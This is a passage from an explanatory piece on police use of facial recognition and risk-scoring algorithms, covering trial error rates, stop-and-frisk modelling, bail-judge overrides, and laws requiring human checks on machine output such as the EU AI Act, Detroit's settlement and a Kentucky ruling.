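Live recognition is easier to assess, because police can usually find out on the spot whether an alert is right. Western Australia's police ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with cameras on or beside marked vans. The software compared passers-by with a list that included suspects, missing persons and people with outstanding warrants. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives figures for the first three months, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* gives the final figures.

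| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

The police publicised false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which is about one in 150,000. This is the chance that the system will wrongly flag someone who walks past the van. Once an officer has received an alert, the chance that it is wrong is about one in 32. Both figures are correct, but the officer needs the second because she is about to stop somebody.

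Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposes a third measure. He argues that nobody will know the true error rate until the 122 people have been to court, and that it will be 50% if half of them are not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). This conflates false matches with failed prosecutions. A court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, so convictions would help to show whether the arrests were worthwhile, but not whether the software matched the right face.

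The police figures cannot show how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras without setting off an alert, and a strict matching threshold would increase that number. Police could measure these misses by putting volunteers on the list and sending them past the cameras, much as airports test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans.

The software has clearly improved. When South Wales Police first used live recognition, at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of the 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. In Western Australia, 97% were right. Officers in Cardiff had good reason to start ignoring alerts. When most alerts are correct, automation bias becomes the greater danger, because an officer who has seen 30 correct alerts in a row has little reason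 to expect the next to be false.

Short lists also reduce wrong alerts. Early in the Australian trial, the list held about 4,000 people. If it stayed that length, the software made about 5.5 billion comparisons between a passer-by and a listed person, and nine of them produced a wrong alert, or about one in 600 million. At that error rate, a police search of one face against three billion pictures would still find about five lookalikes. So the Australian result doesn't justify the search that found Lipps, even before allowing for the poorer pictures that investigators often have to use.

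### After a correct alert

Police in Western Australia did not arrest most of the people the software correctly identified. If each arrest followed a separate alert, 161 of the 283 correct alerts led to no arrest. Officers identified 146 registered sex offenders and found ten people whose welfare they wanted to check. Being on the list was therefore often no reason for an arrest, and officers had to find out what the person was doing before deciding how to act.

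London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25, 10 of them false, and made 962 arrests. Essex Police scanned 383,356 faces between October 2023 and early 2025 and received 61 alerts, one of them false. Officers spoke to or otherwise dealt with people 57 times and made 11 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

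| Police force | Wrong alerts | Arrests for every 100 correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 10 of 2,077 (0.5%) | about 47 |
| Essex, 2023–25 | 1 of 61 (1.6%) | about 18 |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 9 of 292 (3.1%) | about 43 |

The forces may have put different kinds of people on their lists, so Essex's low arrest figure doesn't show that its officers are more lenient than London's. With only one mistake in 61 alerts, Essex's true error rate could easily be several times higher or lower. All these counts come from the police themselves, and none is large enough to show whether wrong alerts fall more often on one ethnic group. Laboratory tests suggest that any such bias depends on the match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that police in London and South Wales use, and found no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 0.6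 or above, but more false matches at lower ones.

A correct alert can be useful. In July, Western Australia's cameras picked out a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days. It is harder to say how many of the 122 people police would have found anyway, or whether the arrests justify scanning nearly 1.4 million faces. Sarah Schwartz of Australia's Human Rights Law Centre doubts that they do, and points out that every wrong match might lead police to detain or question a real person because of a software error.

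### When the person says he is someone else

Police arrested none of the nine people wrongly flagged in Western Australia, according to the police commissioner, Col Blanch. He said that officers spoke with each of them and asked relevant questions, and that nobody complained. The rules required officers to verify every alert themselves and barred arrests based on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The commissioner's is the only account of these conversations, and people whom armed officers have just stopped by mistake may not feel like complaining. Even so, being stopped and questioned is far less serious than spending 163 days in custody.

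The officers in the street found their mistakes with only minutes to do so, but Fargo's detectives missed theirs despite having weeks. It helped that the street officers could see the person, and that everyone present would have noticed if they hadn't asked questions. Fargo's detectives knew the person who could have answered only as a name on a form until armed officers came to the house.

Blanch compared an alert to a member of the public pointing out a suspect. The comparison is good because an officer given such a tip would normally ask some questions before making an arrest. Anyone can deny being the wanted man, so the officer should ask for proof of name and date of birth, or look for a scar or tattoo that the police have on record. A lookalike carrying a bank card and a driving licence can clear himself quickly, but one who is out for a run without papers will need longer, and so might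 someone who speaks little English.

An officer can still go wrong here, as the police did with Dillon, by treating the match as proof that the answer is a lie. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, audited five forces and warned in *Facial recognition in policing* (August 2026) that a false match can lead to wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest. The risk grows as more forces take up the cameras. Police in England and Wales deployed them 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, about three-quarters of them in 2024 and 2025, according to Jacques (2025), in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. In January 2026, the Home Office announced it would buy 40 more camera vans. Many of the officers who work beside them will be new to the technology, and the inspectors found that inexperienced investigators were most likely to misunderstand a match.

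British officers in South Wales and Gwent can now also photograph someone and search for his face with a phone app, mainly when he cannot or will not say who he is. By then the officer has already asked a question, and she uses the software only because she got no usable answer. She can check a result against the person in front of her, which Fargo's detectives could not do. But the software plays no part in her decision to approach him.

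## Street searches chosen by officers and by a statistical model

An officer who stops someone without an alert from a machine relies only on her own judgement. New York's police recorded millions of such stops on a standard form between 2004 and 2012, so researchers could check how often the officers were right about weapons and test whether a statistical model would have picked out the stops worth making.

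### Reasonable suspicion and stop-and-frisk

American police may briefly detain someone in the street if they have reasonable suspicion, a standard that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in *Terry v. Ohio*. The officer must be able to point to facts that would make a reasonable person suspect a crime. This requires more than a hunch but less evidence than an arrest. Before frisking someone (patting them down for weapons), the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. A conversation does not count as a stop if a reasonable person would feel free to end it, so an officer can ask a question before deciding whether to detain someone.

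In *Floyd v. City of New York*, the federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) set out undisputed figures on how New York's police used this power. Police made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, and the yearly number rose from 314,000 in 2004 to 686,000 in 2011. They frisked 52% of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5% of the frisks. In 88% of the stops, they neither arrested the person nor issued a summons. Black people made up 52% of those stopped but about 23% of the city's residents.

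Scheindlin held the city liable for violating the constitutional rights to protection from unreasonable searches and equal treatment by the law. She found that at least 200,000 stops had lacked reasonable suspicion and thought the true number was probably far higher. Officers could tick boxes on the form such as "furtive movements" (ticked on about 42% of forms) and "high crime area" (about 55%) without explaining what they had seen. She thought the plaintiffs' expert had been too cautious in not classing a stop as unjustified if the officer ticked both.

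She also found that the police department had pressed officers to make a certain number of stops. An officer who needs one more stop before her shift ends has little room for what Scarman called the art of suiting action to circumstances. The New York figures therefore show how officers chose under pressure, and officers left to choose freely might have done better.

The ruling did not ban stop-and-frisk. Scheindlin stressed that she was judging whether the practice was lawful, not whether it reduced crime. The ABA Journal reported that after Bill de Blasio became mayor, the city agreed to drop its objections to her findings under a proposed settlement that recognised a court-appointed monitor.

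### A probability for every stop

In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) estimated the probability that each stop would find a weapon, using what the officer could have known just before making it. They studied only stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon, about 760,000 between 2008 and 2012. Those stops have a fairly clear result, whereas an arrest depends partly on another discretionary decision by the officer.

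They used logistic regression, a method that works much like the multiplication of odds in the earlier example of a detector and a follow-up question. Each fact about a stop multiplies the odds of finding a weapon by some factor, and a computer chooses the factors that fit past stops well. They went through these steps:

1. They took 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010 and used what officers had recorded about each, including the person's age, sex, race and build, the time and place, how long the officer had watched, and the reasons she had ticked.
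2. They added the share of weapon stops nearby that had found something in the previous year, giving the closest stops the most weight.
3. They let facts count in pairs, because the same sign may mean more in one place than in another. This brought the number of variables to 7,705.
4. They used the result to estimate a probability for each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012, which the model had not seen.

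When the model compared a stop in which officers had found a weapon with one in which they had not, it ranked the first higher 83% of the time. Its probabilities were also realistic. For example, officers found a weapon in roughly 10% of the stops to which it gave a 10% chance.

The average stop had a 3% chance of finding a weapon, but 43% of stops had less than a 1% chance. Officers found most of the weapons in a small number of stops where the chance was higher.

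| Stops in 2011–12, ranked by the model | Share of the weapons found | Approximate stops per weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Best 6% | 50% | 4 |
| Next 52% | 40% | 43 |
| Last 42% | 10% | 140 |

The last column follows from the 3% average. If the police had made only the 6% of these stops most likely to find a weapon, they would have stopped about 271,000 fewer people and still found half the weapons.

"Weapon" usually meant a knife. Between 2008 and 2012, officers found a knife in about 77% of the successful stops and a gun in 12%. In 95% of the 2011–12 stops, the chance of finding a gun was below 1%.

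No court has said what probability counts as reasonable suspicion, so a 1% chance that someone is carrying a weapon does not prove that the stop was illegal. Goel and colleagues note that 1% could be at least ten times the chance for an ordinary New Yorker. But they think being more likely than average to carry a weapon is too low a standard, since the law requires an officer to suspect the particular person of a crime.

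### Race and place

Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped for this reason, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the Black people. This looks like a lower standard of suspicion for Black and Hispanic people, but part of the gap came from where officers made the stops. They stopped people of every race on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, especially in public housing, and most of the people they stopped there were Black or Hispanic.

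To separate the two causes, Goel and colleagues had the model recalculate each Black person's probability as if he were white and everything else about the stop were the same. The average rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. Officers therefore seem to have stopped Black people on less evidence than they required for white people in similar circumstances. The calculation can't show whether the cause was hostility or a mistaken belief about who carries weapons.

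Making only the most promising tenth of stops would have reduced the share involving Black people from 61% to 44%. However, the model used each person's race in its estimates, which police would struggle to defend in court. A simpler version without race would have reduced the share to 49%.

### Scoring one stop

No officer can work through 7,705 variables in the street, so Goel and colleagues reduced the model to a short scoring rule. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity, and 1 for a suspicious bulge. The officer adds up the points and makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold set for the area. Most of the other reasons on the form, including "furtive movements", had no predictive value in the simplified model, and the rule omits them.

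Suppose an officer is on patrol at night in an area where the threshold is 2. A man with a bulge under his jacket sees her, turns round and walks off, glancing back. She could tick "suspicious bulge", "furtive movements", "changed direction", "time of day" and "high crime area", but he scores only 1, so she lets him go. If she had also heard screams from the alley he had just left, he would score 2 and she would stop him. Another man who strolls past with what looks like a knife handle sticking out of his pocket scores 3, although she has ticked only one box.

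The points reflect how much each sign changes the odds. In the simplified model, before rounding, a suspicious bulge multiplies the odds of a weapon by about 1.8 and a suspicious object by about 13. If someone with none of the scoring signs has a 1% chance of carrying a weapon (odds of 1 to 99), a bulge raises that chance to about 1.8% and a suspicious object raises it to about 12%. A form with only the suspicious-object box ticked can therefore be much stronger evidence than a form with five other boxes ticked, even though five ticks look more convincing.

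This rule would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops, which is nearly as good as the full model. Surprisingly, it sets higher thresholds in many high-crime areas, because officers there had made many stops that found nothing. Those officers may have been quicker to call an object suspicious, or the same signs may have been weaker evidence of a weapon in those areas.

"Evasive response" also scores nothing, which fits the airport evidence that demeanour is a poor guide. The officer in the example could still ask the man about the bulge while leaving him free to walk away. If he showed her a bulky phone, she would not need to frisk him, but she would learn little from a refusal, because an innocent person may refuse on principle.

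### What the model never saw

The model learned only from people whom officers had already stopped, so Goel and colleagues say that an officer should use their rule only for someone she would have stopped anyway. A carpenter with a tool in his belt may never have entered the data, because officers could see he was a carpenter. A computer that gave 3 points to everyone on a busy street carrying an odd-looking object might therefore flag many carpenters.

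The model also depends on officers for its most useful information. A camera can record a shape in a pocket, but an officer decides whether it is a "suspicious object" by considering the shape, the person and the setting. The study shows that a model can do better than officers at ranking what they notice, but not that it can notice these things without them.

How officers filled in the forms may have made the model look better than it was. They recorded their reasons after the stop, when they already knew whether there was a weapon. An officer who has just found a knife has a reason to tick "suspicious object", even if she saw only a vague shape beforehand. That box, the model's strongest predictor, may therefore partly reflect the result it is supposed to predict. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the forms were completed afterwards and cite evidence that officers followed "scripts of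 suspicion" when justifying stops.

The model may also have underestimated an officer's chance of finding a weapon if she noticed something important that the form did not capture. Goel and colleagues think this is a minor problem, because the police designed the form to record what they considered important and the law requires officers to be able to state their reasons.

The percentages cover only the weapons that police found, not all the weapons people carried. Frequent stops may also have discouraged some people from carrying a knife, a benefit that would not appear in the figures. If the police adopted the rule, officers might learn to report suspicious objects more often to reach the threshold, and the scores would then need updating.

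Officers' success rate rose when they made fewer stops. In the last four months of 2012, they made 33,683 weapon stops, and about 3% found a weapon. In the same months of 2013, after the *Floyd* ruling, they made 3,985 stops, and 11% found one. They found about 440 weapons instead of about 1,000, with roughly an eighth as many stops. Goel and colleagues estimate that 17% would have found a weapon if officers had made the same number of stops but chosen those the model ranked highest. So officers achieved more than half of the possible improvement without a model, unless they had become less willing to record stops that found nothing.

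### Judges who overrule a risk score

Researchers have better evidence about human overrides from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) explains that this decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. Judges released nearly half of the defendants that the paper's algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56% failed to appear in court and 63% were rearrested. Stricter judges seemed to choose the additional defendants they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest.

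That comparison does not show what happens when judges see a score and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. Software scored each defendant on facts such as age, previous convictions and current charges, and then recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

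A judge might overrule the algorithm because she is more lenient, without being any worse at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released almost everyone, so their results give a good idea of how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues extended this pattern to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

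On average, for every 1,000 defendants the judges released, about 24 more missed a court date or were arrested for a new crime than if the algorithm had chosen which 1,000 to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overruling it at random.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled the software about as often, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances when setting bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated news. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed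 more low-risk defendants without preventing more misconduct.

This is encouraging evidence that people can add something to a score, but it would be difficult to let only the best judges overrule it. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones. The overall result also depends on the estimates for jailed defendants. Unless the analysis uses the random assignment of cases, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

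### Why bail differs from a street stop

Police have already arrested everyone a bail judge considers, so the judge has a complete list, while an officer has to pick someone from everyone who walks past. Researchers can study defendants whom one judge would have jailed but another released, but they usually know nothing about the people an officer ignored.

The two models also differ in the information available to them. A bail algorithm can use court records of a defendant's previous convictions before the judge has looked at him, but the stop-and-frisk model could be used only after an officer had noticed something. Judges in the bail study had to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, while police may stop people for several reasons, such as to find weapons, gather information or be seen in the neighbourhood.

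The judges also had little chance to learn anything new by asking questions. According to Angelova and colleagues, they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study therefore provides little evidence about an officer who doubts a score, asks a good question and changes her mind because of the answer. An officer in the street can do this, but she may have only seconds and may be frightened, which could make her overrides worse than a judge's.

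A recommendation may influence people even if it contains no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides* that the judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows the advice may, for example, expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

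Fear of blame can also make a judge stricter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the change had little effect on defendants' misconduct. Police officers might respond to a score in the same way. An officer who ignored software's advice to stop someone would have to explain herself if that person later stabbed somebody, but hardly anyone would ask her to explain a fruitless search that the software had recommended.

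### Two legal views of a machine's suspicion

Lawyers disagree about how to respond to the dangers of police discretion. *Discretionless Policing* (2007), by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, recommends using technology to reduce discretion so that officers have less opportunity to abuse it. A speed camera, for example, photographs every car above the limit, so no officer has to choose whom to pull over. But people still choose where to put the camera, and a city could target one neighbourhood that way.

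The scoring rule would limit discretion in a similar but weaker way. An officer would still decide whom to watch and what looked suspicious, but in an area with a threshold of 1 or more, she could not stop someone merely for "furtive movements". The protection would depend on the threshold, which the police could set low enough to allow nearly every stop they made before. Goel and colleagues' own version had a threshold of zero in many areas, particularly in lower Manhattan, so officers in those areas could have carried on as usual.

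Kiel Brennan-Marquez, another legal scholar, argues in *Plausible Cause* that a high probability is not enough to justify a search unless someone can give reasons for it that a judge can examine. In the full stop-and-frisk model, for example, one of the largest weights lowered the estimated chance of a weapon for stops made on Mondays in a particular precinct, and another did the same for stops in August in a different precinct. These may have been real patterns or accidents of the data, but an officer could hardly tell a court that she searched a man partly because it was not Monday. If she gave only the final probability, he could not dispute it the way he could dispute her claim that she saw a knife handle in his pocket, perhaps with a witness or a video.

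A reason for a stop can be easy to explain and still not help predict who has a weapon. Officers used reasons such as "He moved furtively in a high-crime area" hundreds of thousands of times, yet "furtive movements" did not improve the simplified model's predictions. Courts would be better off with both the officer's reason for suspecting this person and a record of how often that reason has proved correct. Goel, Perelman and Shroff, writing with David Sklansky, want courts to treat stops as programmes instead of isolated events and to become more comfortable with statistical proof of discrimination. Each stop still needs a reason that applies to the person stopped, because a programme's average cannot show whether an individual stop was justified.

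Joh herself warned in 2022 that automation can make police less accountable. Vagle develops that concern in his 2026 essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, arguing that automation bias helps police avoid responsibility for the software's mistakes. His main example is the Fargo case in which Angela Lipps was arrested after a false face match. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the misunderstandings among officers in the Home Office's survey suggest that the risk extends beyond Fargo.

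When there is time, police could reduce several of these problems by having an officer say her reasons aloud to a body camera before she approaches someone. Finding a knife could not then influence what she claimed to have seen, and neither could the model's score if she received it only after recording her reasons. A court could compare her words with the video, and researchers could check more fairly which of her reasons were good.

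## Laws that require a person to check the machine

A recording of an officer's reasons can show afterwards whether she thought for herself. Lawmakers and courts have mostly tried to make her think beforehand, by requiring someone to check a machine's output before anyone acts on it. Under some rules, the checker only has to look at the same two pictures again, while others require evidence that doesn't depend on the pictures.

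### What European law asks of an overseer

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, and lie detectors for police or border guards like the one iBorderCtrl tried to build. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the oversight rule as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

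- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

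These powers are useful only to an overseer with a reason to use them, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show her more than the system's output. She may understand the software perfectly and be free to reject a face match, but still have no way of knowing that the match is wrong. The company also has to enable her "to remain aware" of automation bias, but nobody has to show that she can resist it.

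Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for identifying people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the front of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

A second checker helps less than expected if both checkers look at the same pictures. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But most of these mistakes probably come from a strong resemblance, which would fool both checkers. If half the false matches were close lookalikes who fooled each checker 80% of the time, and the other half fooled nobody, each checker would still confirm 40% overall. Both would then confirm 32%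 (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the second checker would stop only a fifth of the mistakes that got past the first.

The two-person rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. One practical reason for this exception is that an officer at a border post at night may have no colleague to ask. But police and border guards can detain people, so the exception covers the users whose mistakes do the most harm. A company matching faces at stadium gates could not use the exception.

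None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including face identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

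A separate part of the Act already limits how police use live facial recognition in public places. Eurasia Review's opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* explains that police may use it only for certain purposes and may not base a decision that legally harms someone solely on its output. The word "solely" matters because a detective who adds a witness's choice from a photo line-up has something besides the output, even though the witness may have chosen the suspect because of the same resemblance.

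### Detroit's demand for independent evidence

Detroit's rule closes that gap. The city's police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match, and in 2024 the city settled his lawsuit. It paid him $300,000, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and accepted stricter procedures. Eurasia Review describes them:

1. A detective cannot put someone in a line-up because of a face match alone.
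2. She cannot ask for an arrest warrant on the basis of a face match plus the line-up identification that resulted from it.
3. She has to document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor has to review the case.

The second rule would have blocked the warrant for Robert Dillon. The warrant rested on a 93% match and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026).

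Without such a rule, a court may accept an arrest based on a face match and a victim's identification. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, before the settlement, after they put her picture in a line-up because of a face match and a carjacking victim picked her. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the officer, in the judge's view, was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Her lawyer, who planned to appeal, said investigators should have kept investigating.

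Eurasia Review offers a simple test of whether evidence is independent, which is to take the software's suggested name out of the case file and see what still connects the person to the crime. A fingerprint on the stolen goods still would, but the line-up identification would not, because the witness would never have seen the suspect's picture.

The settlement binds only Detroit. It requires detectives to find evidence against the suspect but, according to Eurasia Review, does not expressly require them to look for evidence that would clear him. The article recommends that police investigate a credible alibi before making an arrest.

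### Western Australia's rule for live alerts

Eurasia Review reports that under the Western Australian police's published policy, a live alert alone gives an officer no grounds to arrest someone or use any other police power. So an alert alone doesn't justify a compulsory search either. The officer can still approach the person and start a conversation, as anyone could.

This policy suits live recognition well, because the person is present and a conversation takes little effort. But it depends on the person feeling free to leave, and few people do when an armed officer has just approached them from a marked van. The police also wrote the policy themselves, so they could presumably relax it without asking a court or parliament.

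### The Kentucky ruling on Alain Vizcay Osorio

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether a detective can rely on a face match alone. His ruling lets a lawsuit continue without deciding who should win. The facts below are allegations, which a judge must accept as true at this stage. They come from *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a report on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial.

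In August 2024 a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence looked fake and refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software, which returned a police photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black and had facial hair, but their heads, features, haircuts and skin tones differed.

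Kilmer then swore a complaint to get a warrant. He wrote that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but did not mention facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, although ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024. Osorio spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

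Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the lawsuit in his favour without hearing evidence. Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule, and said no court had yet ruled against relying only on facial recognition.

Meredith refused. An arrest requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, and he held that a detective cannot leave that assessment to AI. In his words, the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He thought any reasonable officer would know this even without an earlier case on the point. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. When the answer is yes, the detective gets a warrant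 by telling the court that he used "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought trusting either without question was much the same.

The ruling may protect fewer people than its language suggests. Meredith relied partly on the claim that Kilmer had hidden the source of the name from the court that issued the warrant, and partly on how little the two men looked alike. A detective who disclosed using the software and whose suspect closely resembled the offender might get a different ruling, as might one with a line-up identification. Evidence could also change the outcome in this case, and Meredith said that Kilmer might still win immunity later.

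Florence's police already had a written policy that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) publishes a policy with much the same rule. If the allegations are true, the detective ignored his department's rule and nobody stopped him before the arrest. A supervisor's review, as in Detroit, would have given someone else a chance to ask what the "investigative tools" were. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey committee has advanced a state bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

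### One alert under four rules

Suppose a man uses a stolen bank card to buy four laptops at 2:15 on a Tuesday afternoon. The police don't know his name, so they add a picture from the shop's camera to the watchlist for a camera van. On Friday the van flags Owen Hale, a bus driver who looks a lot like the thief but was driving his bus when the laptops were bought. Here is what each rule would require the police to do if it applied to this alert.

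| Rule | What it requires | Question it forces |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, two-person check | Two trained people separately confirm the match | Do the two faces look the same? |
| Western Australia | An officer finds something beyond the alert before using police powers | What else is there? She will probably ask Hale |
| Detroit | A detective documents independent evidence before seeking a warrant | What connects Hale to the purchase besides his face? |
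| Osorio ruling | A detective corroborates the match and does not mislead the court | The same as in Detroit, though perhaps only once a judge asks |

The two-person check would fail here. Hale does look like the thief, so two careful people could both confirm the match, and neither would have any reason to ask where he was on Tuesday.

Western Australia's rule would protect Hale from immediate arrest, but the officer might still make the obvious mistake of asking only for proof of his name. That clears most people whom a camera mistakes for someone on a list, but the police don't know the thief's name, so Hale's driving licence couldn't show that he was someone else. The officer would have to ask what he was doing on Tuesday afternoon and then check with the bus company.

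Only Detroit's rule would reliably make someone look for evidence other than Hale's face. A detective who had to find independent evidence might ask the shop for the till records, the bank for the card's other purchases, or the bus company for its rota. One call about the rota would settle the matter. But she could also learn that Hale had once bought a printer at the same shop, and count that as the connection she needed. A better rule would make her answer a second question before seeking a warrant: "What would show that he was somewhere else, and have I checked it?"

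The Osorio ruling works mainly through fear of a lawsuit. A detective who expects to be sued for hiding a face match has good reason to mention it in her application. The judge can then ask what other evidence she has, but the disclosure helps Hale only if the judge does ask.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that requiring a person to check an algorithm makes people safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that these policies assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people mostly cannot. He concludes that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps governments adopt faulty or controversial software and lets the agencies and vendors responsible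 escape blame for the harm it does.

A useless check wastes staff time, but Green's main worry is that it makes a bad system acceptable. A city council that would never let software choose whom to arrest might let it suggest names if a detective checks them. If the detective then approves every name, the software is in effect choosing whom to arrest, and the detective takes the blame for its mistakes.

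Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start.

### Experiments on people who oversee biased software

Later experiments mostly support Green's second step. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow software that discriminated as software built to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices, even when the advice was fair. In interviews afterwards, they said that they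 put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the software.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI. People chose applicants of different races equally often when they had no advice from the AI, or when its advice showed no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The advice influenced even some people who thought it poor or unimportant. Preparation can help a little, since people who first took a test of unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the usual stereotypes.

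These overseers were making ordinary office decisions. A police officer deciding whether to arrest someone might be more careful, or more hurried. Biased advice is also harder to catch than a plain mistake. Each recommendation may look reasonable, and the bias appears only across many of them, so someone who reviews a single applicant or face match cannot see it.

People sometimes resist software too much, as in the lie-detection experiments, and the judges who overruled a bail algorithm mostly did worse than it. But airport screeners found many of the bombs that simulated software had missed, and Western Australia's police say they arrested nobody because of a wrong alert. Neither group had to rely on the machine's verdict alone, because the screeners had been trained to recognise bombs and the officers could talk to the person in front of them. The people in the hiring experiments could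 not ring an applicant's former employer, so we can learn little from those results about an overseer who can ask questions.

### Oversight that someone has tested

The best reply to Green is that organisations can design oversight properly and test whether it works. Governance specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say its effectiveness depends on an overseer with enough "AI literacy, training and authority", and they do not consider it a complete answer to the risks.

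Overseers need time, though how much depends on the case. A reviewer who has a few seconds to assess a possible gun can do little more than look at it. A detective with a face match from a month-old fraud usually has days, and a rule could require her to use them. Extra time helps little without independent information, such as a work rota or a bank record.

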